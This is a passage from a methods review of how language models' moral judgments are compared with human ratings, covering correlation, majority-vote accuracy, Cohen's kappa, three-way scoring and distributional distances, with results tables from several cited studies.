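Schröder and colleagues also wrote a second version of each of their 30 scenarios that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. They expected models to respond to the familiar wording and miss the change. They argued that a language model learns from text, so it should do well on sentences that resemble its training data, whether or not the meaning is the same.

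The researchers gave four models the same instructions as their 374 participants, along with some rated examples, and asked each question ten times. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| | r with people, original | r with people, reworded | r between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
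|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when the scenarios were reworded. The human mean switched between good and bad for eight of the 30 scenarios, while the model's rating never did. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more, but they still matched human ratings less closely than before the rewording, and Centaur's extra training on human responses made no visible difference. The evidence that these two models respond to rewording differently from people is also weaker than for the two GPT models. Each model's ratings of the two versions correlated more strongly than the human ratings did (0.54), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

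The rewording also narrowed the spread of the human means from 2.94 to 1.29, and 29 of the 30 new means fall in the gap that the original scenarios left empty. A narrower spread lowers r by itself, so part of the drop would have happened even if the models had understood every sentence.

The narrower range of human means seems to explain only a small part of the drop in GPT-4o-mini's correlation. The range formula predicts a fall from 0.99 to about 0.96 at the new spread, but the correlation fell to 0.53. The formula's assumptions fit two clusters poorly, so absolute error is a useful second check. GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points, which a narrower range cannot explain, so the model did rate many of the new sentences wrongly.

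### Were the new sentences too confusing?

Dillion and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper that some of the reworded sentences hardly make sense. One describes a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another an elevator door closes on an "elderly mosquito". If a sentence confuses people, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model. Schröder and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned participants that some behaviours would seem bizarre and asked them to give a rating anyway.

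To test their explanation, Dillion and colleagues had people rate how confusing each scenario was. Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios: the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the originals. Across all the scenarios in the analysis, the models' absolute error was about half a point larger for each extra point of confusion.

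The researchers then estimated how much of the models' poor performance on the reworded scenarios these differences could explain. Across the four models they tested, including GPT-5, absolute error was 1.08 points higher on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion cut the gap to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for both confusion and the spread of human ratings cut it to 0.44, which was no longer significant. They concluded that unstable human judgments probably caused a large part of the poor performance.

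The first adjustment is good evidence that confusion mattered. The second is harder to interpret. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one as large as the original. People may also disagree about a sentence that is clear but morally contested. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their result doesn't rule out models doing worse on harder cases. A set with no scenarios rated near the middle of the scale leaves out many contested cases, so adjusting for disagreement may remove some of the difficulty that the new sentences introduced.

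GPT-4o-mini's six largest errors on the reworded scenarios also fit the confusion explanation poorly:

| Original act | Reworded act | Human mean | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
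| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbour | … on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner | … looked for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves | … before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

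Only the mosquito sentence is absurd. The others are ordinary, if slightly stiff, and the model gave each of them almost the same rating as before. Confusing sentences probably made the models look worse than they were, but GPT-4o-mini also failed on clear ones. It is a small model, and because Dillion and colleagues report the adjusted gap for their four models together, their analysis doesn't show whether GPT-5 makes the same mistakes.

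### Seventy-two new scenarios

Dillion and colleagues also wrote 72 new scenarios by revising older ones. They varied how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the person affected was, and whether the act was intentional. People found the new scenarios about as clear as the originals, with average confusion ratings of 1.58 and 1.44. Another worry about the older sets was that they might be in the models' training data, which is unlikely for the new scenarios.

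| Model | r, older scenarios | r, new scenarios | Mean squared error, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All four correlations fell slightly. Absolute error averaged only 0.08 points higher on the new scenarios than on the older ones they were based on, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against the idea that models match people only on scenarios the models have already seen. It is also the most recent evidence of the four models' accuracy on unfamiliar moral scenarios, although OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models.

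GPT-4o-mini's mean squared error was 1.43 on these new scenarios and about 9.1 on Schröder and colleagues' rewordings. Confusion accounts for some of the difference, but the tests also require different things of a model. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words and reversed or removed the moral point, so a model had to notice one small change. Dillion and colleagues changed features that psychologists already know to affect moral judgment, such as harm and intent. A model that tends to overlook a single decisive word could do well on Dillion and colleagues' test and still fail Schröder and colleagues'.

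The correlations from 0.89 to 0.95 also don't show how well the models judge degrees of wrongness. Dillion and colleagues give one correlation per model for all 72 new scenarios. If those scenarios also divide into clearly good and clearly bad acts, that division could produce most of the correlation, as it did for GPT-4o-mini on the 30 original scenarios. Separate correlations for good and bad acts would show how well the models judge degrees within each group.

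In the same paper, the researchers asked the three OpenAI models to estimate how confusing people would find each scenario. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the human confusion ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. A researcher could therefore use a newer model to catch unclear wording before paying participants. Screening out every scenario on which people disagree would be a mistake, though, because it would remove many of the contested cases and leave the easy ones at the ends of the scale.

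### Comparing correlations from different sets

Correlations from different sets of scenarios don't show which of two models is closer to people's judgments. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on scenarios whose mean human ratings have a spread of 2.9, and another scores 0.80 on scenarios with a spread of 1.5. By the range formula, the second model would score about 0.93 on the wider set, which is higher than the first model's 0.90.

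*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a real example of the problem, although it isn't about moral judgment. It compared human and AI ratings of language models' behavior on traits such as guardedness. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.63 when the AI scores came from all 2,500 replies, and 0.78 when they came only from the 300 that people had rated. The researchers had picked those 300 to include low, middle and high scores, and they warn that the wider range makes agreement look better. The range may not explain the whole difference, because only the 0.78 correlation is based on human and AI ratings of the same replies.

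Readers can make such adjustments only if a paper reports the spread of its human means, and even then the formula is unreliable when the scenarios form two clusters. The good-or-bad predictor is a more robust comparison because it requires only the human means. On Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, it matches GPT-4o-mini's correlation. On their reworded scenarios, where most human means are close to the middle, the model compares far less favorably with this predictor, because the predictor uses the sign of each human mean and so counts an act rated 0.04 as good and one rated −0.01 as bad.

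## Matching the majority verdict

Majority-vote accuracy measures how often a model's verdict on a scenario matches that of most people, without considering degrees of wrongness. Computer scientists often use it because it is easy to calculate and to compare across models.

### From verdicts to a score

The researcher collects people's verdicts on each scenario, takes the majority label and counts how often the model's verdict equals it:

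accuracy = (scenarios on which the model's verdict equals the majority label) / (all scenarios)

Models sometimes refuse to answer, so accuracy depends on whether the denominator includes refusals. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) counts only the scenarios on which the model gives a definite answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 scenarios and gets 60 right. Its accuracy is 86% under this rule, but 60% if refusals count as errors. A model that declines the hard scenarios can therefore outscore one that attempts them all.

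### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that researchers still use. Its five parts cover commonsense morality (whether someone clearly should not have done something), deontology (whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable), justice (whether people deserve what they claim or have good grounds for treating others differently), utilitarianism (which of two situations is more pleasant), and virtue ethics (whether a character trait fits what someone did).

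Online workers wrote most of the examples in ETHICS, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing to keep the cases clear-cut. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason. ETHICS therefore tests whether a model's judgments match what nearly everyone agrees on, and a high score doesn't show how the model judges dilemmas.

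*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model built specifically to predict moral judgments. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments, including some from ETHICS. On examples held back from training, its answers matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4.

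All of these systems are now old, and the comparison favoured Delphi, which was trained on data from the same collection as the test. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt, so many of its earlier errors probably occurred because it had not been shown how the workers used the labels.

### Scores of recent models

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested three models on 400 scenarios from each of three collections:

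| Accuracy (%) | Moral Stories | ETHICS | Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 67.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.9 | 59.9 | 50.2 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Moral Stories gives the model a moral norm and two actions, one written to follow the norm and one to break it. In one story, the norm is to keep children safe, and a father installs either security cameras or an electric fence. In a smaller trial, all six OpenAI models tested scored 100 out of 100, so this collection can no longer separate good models from better ones. Social Chemistry 101 looks much harder, mainly because the model must choose the exact point on a five-point scale.

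GPT-5's 67.4% on ETHICS averages four very different scores: 84% on deontology, 73% on both justice and utilitarianism, and 40% on virtue. For the virtue part, workers had listed a few traits for each scenario, most of which did not fit. All three models said too often that a trait applied, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5 misunderstands character.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers get answers from the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) raised the accuracy on commonsense morality of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% with a method that needs no human labels. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt or answer format more than what the model has learned about morality.

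### What the majority label discards

If 51 of 100 people call an act wrong, its majority label is "wrong", the same as if all 100 had said so. A model that sides with the other 49 is therefore penalized as much as one that contradicts a unanimous verdict.

Suppose a test has 80 scenarios on which people are unanimous and 20 on which they split 51 to 49. One model gives the minority verdict on ten of the close scenarios and the majority verdict on all the others. A second model errs only on ten of the unanimous scenarios. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first model's verdicts match 90.0% of all the individual human answers, while the second's match only 80.2%. A model with perfect accuracy would match 90.2%.

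When few people judge each scenario, the label may not match the majority view in the population. If 60% of a population would call an act wrong, a majority of three people drawn at random will still label it "not wrong" about 35% of the time.

### How easy scenarios raise accuracy

Because unanimous and contested scenarios count equally, accuracy depends heavily on how many of each the test contains. If a share e of the scenarios is easy, then

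accuracy = e · (accuracy on easy scenarios) + (1 − e) · (accuracy on contested scenarios)

Suppose a model is right on 99% of easy scenarios and 60% of contested ones. It scores 91% on a test set where 80% of the scenarios are easy, and 68% on one where only 20% are.

The mix of easy and contested scenarios can also reverse a ranking. A second model might be right on 95% of easy scenarios and 70% of contested ones. It would score 90% on the first test, just below the first model, and 75% on the second, well above it. The two models tie when about 71% of the scenarios are easy.

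This pattern is realistic, since Russo and colleagues found that models match people much better on high-consensus dilemmas than on contested ones. Discarding scenarios with low agreement, as in ETHICS, therefore removes the ones on which models do worst. Reporting accuracy separately for each consensus level would solve the problem, but it requires many verdicts per scenario.

### Cohen's kappa

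Accuracy can be high because the scenarios are easy or because most of them have the same majority label. If the majority label is "wrong" for 90 of 100 scenarios, a program that always answers "wrong" has an accuracy of 90%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His statistic, kappa, compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own proportions:

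κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For two verdicts, pₑ is the share of "wrong" labels times the share of "wrong" answers, plus the same product for "not wrong". The program that always answers "wrong" has a pₑ of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative kappa.

The ETHICS samples that Huang and colleagues used show why the correction is needed. In the virtue sample, 88.3% of the labels were "trait does not apply", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored far above GPT-5's 40%. Even if GPT-5 recognized every trait that did apply, its kappa would be only about 0.1. In the utilitarianism sample, the correct answer was the same option every time, so pₒ and pₑ both equal the share of the model's answers that name that option, and kappa is 0 for any model that ever gives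 a different answer. GPT-5's 73% on this sample therefore does not show whether it can tell the better situation from the worse one.

That last example also exposes kappa's weakness, which is that it falls when one verdict dominates, even if the model is just as good at recognizing each kind of act. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the acts that people call wrong and on 90% of those they don't:

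| Share of scenarios labelled "wrong" | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

The fraction is the model's error rate divided by the error rate expected by chance. As one verdict becomes more common, the error rate expected by chance falls, so a model with the same 10% error rate scores worse. Kappas from tests with different proportions of "wrong" labels therefore aren't comparable, just as correlations from tests with different ranges aren't. A simple remedy is to report accuracy separately for each verdict. Here the model's accuracy stays at 90% on both verdicts whatever the proportion of labels, while the program that always answers "wrong" gets 100% on cases labeled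 "wrong" and 0% on the rest.

### Three-way scoring

Three-way scoring adds a third category that gives a model credit for recognizing that people are divided, which accuracy and kappa do not. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people whether each act was permissible. They labeled a dilemma "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They sorted the models' answers into the same three categories, using the probability of "yes" where they could and otherwise asking the model for a category directly.

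The extra category makes the test stricter in most cases, but not in all:

| Share of people who say yes | Model's probability of yes | Two-way score | Three-way score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | Match | Match |
| 0.58 | 0.95 | Match | Miss |
| 0.59 | 0.61 | Match | Miss |
| 0.52 | 0.47 | Miss | Match |

The second row has the largest effect in practice. *MoCa* labels 23 dilemmas "yes", 10 "no" and 29 ambiguous. A model that gave the majority verdict every time, with complete confidence, would score 100% for accuracy on the usual two-way test but match only 33 of the 62 three-way labels, or 53%.

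The third row shows a drawback of sharp cut-offs, since two nearly identical numbers count as a mismatch while 0.95 and 0.65 count as a match. The labels are also noisy with 25 people per dilemma. If a population were evenly split, a sample of 25 would still fall outside the ambiguous band about 23% of the time.

GPT-4 matched the human category on 41.9% of the dilemmas, in the same year that GPT-3.5 achieved its correlation of 0.95. Delphi, which scored 92.8% on everyday judgments, matched 22.6%. Both results are dated, but match rates should still be compared with a simple baseline. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have matched 46.8%, more than any model in the study. On the dilemmas where people were not divided, Nie and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than guessing. It would rate a randomly chosen "yes" dilemma as more permissible than a randomly chosen "no" dilemma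 about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In March 2026, Sauter and Schirmer used the same cut-offs to compare 22 models with people on 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Agreement ranged from 0.30 for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.45, so newer models did no better than some older ones. But with only 20 dilemmas, GPT-5.1's score represents nine matches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66, which includes the top score.

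The newer models do poorly largely because their answers are rarely close to an even split. The human answers were within 0.2 of an even split on 60% of the dilemmas, while those of the GPT and Claude 4.5 models were that close on at most 20%. The study also has an unusual rule for refusals. If a model never gives a valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers record a probability of 0.5 for that form. A model that refused every form would therefore count as "ambiguous" on every dilemma and match people on exactly the dilemmas where they are divided.

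### Same verdict, different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, have the most detailed recent figures for majority-vote accuracy. They picked 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, leaving out those that a reader could settle from facts or wording alone. Three people, from a pool of five, judged every item afresh. The table gives the share of items on which each model matched the new majority label:

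| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemma 27B | GaMS 27B | GaMS 12B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.910 |
| Deontology | 0.939 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.735 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Justice | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.919 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.505 |
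| Virtue | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| **Overall** | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.785 |

The overall figures hide some large differences. Gemma 12B does as well as the leading models on virtue but no better than chance on utilitarianism. All seven models score at least 0.84 on virtue, where GPT-5 scored 40% with the original labels. The two studies used different models, prompts and items, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the new labels.

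Kappa was between 0.849 and 0.857 for the three leading models and 0.818 for Gemma 27B. Among the annotators, agreement between pairs was 0.881, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.755. The models thus appear to agree with people far better than people agree with one another, but the two kappas rest on different chance levels. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

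pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

which is about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for the annotators. On a question with two options, two raters who agree 89% of the time can't have a chance agreement much below 0.5. The likeliest explanation for the 0.22 is that the researchers pooled the labels from all five parts, so that "morally wrong" and "trait exhibited" counted as two categories among many. With the annotators' chance level, the leading models' kappas would be about 0.76 or 0.77, nearly the same as the annotators' own.

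The annotators' agreement also shows how easy the items were. When three people choose between two options, either all three pairs agree or only one does. An average pairwise agreement of 0.881 therefore means that the annotators were unanimous on about 82% of the items and split two to one on the other 18%. A model that matched every unanimous label and guessed at random on the rest would score about 0.91, slightly more than Claude. The leading models' scores of 0.88 to 0.89 are therefore compatible with having no skill on the contested items.

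Machidon and colleagues were mainly interested in reasons, so for commonsense morality, deontology and justice, they also had people and models choose reasons for their verdicts from fixed lists. In one deontology item, someone asks a driver whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

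The same difference appears throughout the deontology part. "Irrelevant" was the annotators' most common reason, at 37.9%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When naming the moral principle, annotators most often chose keeping promises, which the models chose much less often. The difference was smaller in commonsense morality, where respectfulness made up 25.7% of the leading models' reasons and 18.4% of the annotators'.

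To measure these differences, the researchers subtracted each reason's share of the annotators' choices from its share of the model's choices, then averaged the absolute differences across all the listed reasons. If annotators use three reasons 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a model uses them 30%, 50% and 20%, the deviation is (20 + 20 + 0) / 3, or about 13 percentage points. Claude and Gemini had almost the same accuracy, but Gemini's deviation was substantially higher.

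One drawback of the measure is that its maximum depends on the number of reasons listed. The absolute differences total at most 200 points, so the largest possible deviation is 50 points on a list of four reasons but only 20 on a list of ten. The measure also doesn't separate differences in reasons from differences in verdicts. In justice, the leading models chose "deserved" 44.0% of the time and annotators 52.0%, but the models also gave a different verdict on 12% to 18% of the items. Someone who rejects a claim is unlikely to call it deserved, so different verdicts could account for the whole gap. They are a less likely explanation for the deontology result, because the verdicts there nearly always matched.

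People also disagree about reasons. When raters could choose several principles from a list, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both raters chose by the number at least one chose. Between two annotators, this overlap averaged 0.42 in commonsense morality and 0.27 in deontology. Between an annotator and a model, it averaged 0.35 and 0.24, so a model's reasons overlap with a person's almost as much as another person's do. The leading models were much closer to one another, at 0.69 and 0.48, so replacing several annotators with several models would make moral reasoning look more uniform than it is. There were only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and a wider group might have differed even more.

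## Distance between human and model response distributions

Distributional distance compares the share of people who gave each answer with the share of the model's responses that gave it. This shows whether the model reflects how divided people are, which majority-vote accuracy can't show. Lower scores are better, and the score is usually zero when the two distributions are identical.

### Five measures

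For a choice between two verdicts, researchers can use the absolute difference in proportions. If p is the share of people who call an act acceptable, and q is the share of the model's answers that do, then

gap = |p − q|

If 70% of people and 95% of the model's answers call the act acceptable, the gap is 0.25.

Total variation distance extends this to any number of options. With pₖ for the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ for the share of model answers,

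TV = ½ · Σ|pₖ − qₖ|

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it turns up instead. As Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) explain in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, the result is the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the distributions match. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two options it equals the gap.

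Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2:

JS = √[½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(q, m)], where KL(p, m) = Σ pₖ · log₂(pₖ / mₖ)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) prefers Jensen–Shannon distance because it gives the same result in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1. KL has neither property. Papers calculate the Jensen–Shannon measure differently. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) leaves out the square root, so a distance of 0.5 becomes a "divergence" of 0.25. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which lower the maximum divergence from 1 to about 0.69.

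Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, takes the order of the scale into account. It uses cumulative shares, where Pₖ is the share of people who chose option k or anything below it, and Qₖ is the same for the model.

EMD = Σ|Pₖ − Qₖ|

The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of scale points that people's answers would have to move to match the model's distribution. Its maximum is one less than the number of options, and some researchers divide by that maximum to get a score from 0 to 1. The metric treats all steps on the scale as equal, so *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution in interpreting it. On a moral scale, moving from "neutral" to "slightly wrong" may matter more to people than moving between two degrees of "very wrong".

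Cross-entropy measures how surprising people's answers are, given the model's probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ qₖ

Cross-entropy averages a penalty over people's answers. The penalty is 1 bit for an answer the model gave a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits for one it gave 0.01. Cross-entropy isn't a true distance, because even a perfect model scores above zero when people disagree. It also becomes infinite if even one person chooses an option the model gave zero probability. This happens easily when the model's probabilities are estimated by repeated sampling, since a rare answer may never come up. Researchers can replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on the number they pick. The penalty for such an answer is about 10 bits with 0.001 and about 20 bits with 0.000001.

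In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) stopped using cross-entropy to score a competition on predicting disagreement about irony, sarcasm and similar qualities, after earlier research found that it behaves counterintuitively. They used earth mover's distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for unordered labels.

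| Measure | Perfect score | Worst score | Respects the order of the scale | Can be infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in proportions | 0 | 1 | Two options only | No |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | Number of options minus 1 | Yes | No |
| Cross-entropy | Higher the more people disagree | No limit | No | Yes |

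### An example on a five-point scale

Suppose half of the respondents answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5. Model A always answers 3, model B answers 2 and 4 equally often, model C always answers 1, and model D gives all five answers equally often.

| | Mean | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: half 1, half 5 | 3 | | | |
| Model A: always 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
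| Model B: half 2, half 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C: always 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Model D: even spread | 3 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.8 |

Models A and B both have the right mean, so their absolute error is zero. Both also have the worst possible total variation, because neither ever gives an answer that a person gave. Only earth mover's distance distinguishes them. The cumulative share of people is 0.5 at each of the first four points. Model A's cumulative shares are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which differ from people's by 0.5 at all four points, for a total distance of two scale points. Model B's are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which differ by 0.5 at only two points, for a total of one scale point.

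Model C has the lowest total variation, even though it assigns no probability to the answers that half of the people gave and its mean is two points from the human mean. Cross-entropy is infinite for models A, B and C and 2.3 for model D, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

Earth mover's distance is easy to interpret when a model always gives the same answer, because it then equals the average distance between that answer and people's answers. For scenario B, as calculated earlier, this is 2.5 points for a model that always answers −1 and 2.3 points for one that always answers −3. The total variation distance is 1 for the first model, because nobody answered −1, and 0.7 for the second, because 30% of people answered −3.

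Model D has the lowest earth mover's distance in the table, although it uses no information about the question. Its even spread is never very far from any human distribution, and it is especially close when people are divided. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a real example in *Speak vs. Know*. They asked OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, what percentage of people would choose each answer to World Values Survey questions, and compared its figures with the real answers in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. This was probably because Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options.

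Comparing the model with a baseline that spreads its answers evenly across the options helps to catch this. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on predicting human answers, scales each model's total variation distance from the human distribution by the baseline's distance.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments taken from Reddit. Models may have seen the original posts in training, so they had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never recognized as coming from the forum. This makes memorized answers less likely, but the models and the people judged different texts, so details lost in the retelling could account for some of the gap between their judgments.

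The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25. Russo and colleagues also treated their ten models as a panel, taking each reply from one member, which lowered the average gap to 0.22. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The gap between human and model response distributions was small on dilemmas with a consensus level above 0.9. When human judgments were almost evenly split, it rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. On many of these dilemmas, the GPT models gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

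For comparison, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would one that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time without reading the dilemma. Both figures follow from the average consensus level, which is about 0.75 because the dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus level, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0.

The best single models therefore did no better on average than a coin toss. They do contain information that a coin doesn't, because they did well where people agreed, which is where a coin does worst. Where people were almost evenly split, a coin's gap would be about 0.05 and the majority program's about 0.45. The GPT models' gap was 0.34, much closer to the majority program's. The breakdown by consensus level is more informative than the average gap, which doesn't show whether a model fails where people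 agree or where they split.

### Five ways of asking

A distance also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution. In Russo and colleagues' data, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, which removes most of the chance variation in a model's answers, raised the average gap from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The most thorough comparison for moral judgments is in the 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues, who used five methods on the same 144 scenarios. Besides sampling 500 ratings and using the three kinds of estimate described earlier (stated proportions, a bell curve from a mean and standard deviation, and a longer prompt that allows for two peaks), they averaged the stated proportions with the bell curve. In each cell below, the first number is total variation and the second is earth mover's distance in points on the scale from −4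 to 4:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 | 0.61 / 1.22 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 | 0.42 / 1.32 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
| Longer prompt | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.86 |
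| Proportions and bell curve averaged | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 | 0.33 / 0.90 |

The methods rank in almost exactly the same order by Jensen–Shannon distance as by total variation. By total variation, repeated sampling is the worst method for every model. On the same scenarios, GPT-5's distance is 0.27 when it states proportions and 0.54 when it answers 500 times. That difference is far larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 under repeated sampling.

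The best method depends on both the model and the metric. GPT-5 did best with stated proportions, alone or averaged with the bell curve, while GPT-3.5 did best with a mean and standard deviation. For Qwen, the bell curve was best by total variation, and the longer prompt was best by earth mover's distance.

On average, stated proportions match human responses better than repeated sampling does by total variation, but worse by earth mover's distance. Qwen accounts for part of this difference. It gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and on those, Dillion and colleagues found that stating proportions improved its total variation by 0.07 but worsened its earth mover's distance by 0.83 points. This can happen when a model assigns more probability to answers that people gave but puts some of the rest at the wrong end of the scale, because total variation counts a misplaced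 answer the same whether it is one point away or eight.

The bell curve probably did well because most of these scenarios don't split people into two opposing camps, which it can't represent. Stated proportions might do better on scenarios chosen for being controversial.

Repeated sampling scores poorly mainly because the answers vary too little. People's ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35 on average. If ratings followed a bell curve, a program that always gave the exact human mean would have an earth mover's distance of about 1.1. GPT-5's distance under repeated sampling is 1.10, about the same as that program's.

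### A model's own answers and its knowledge of people

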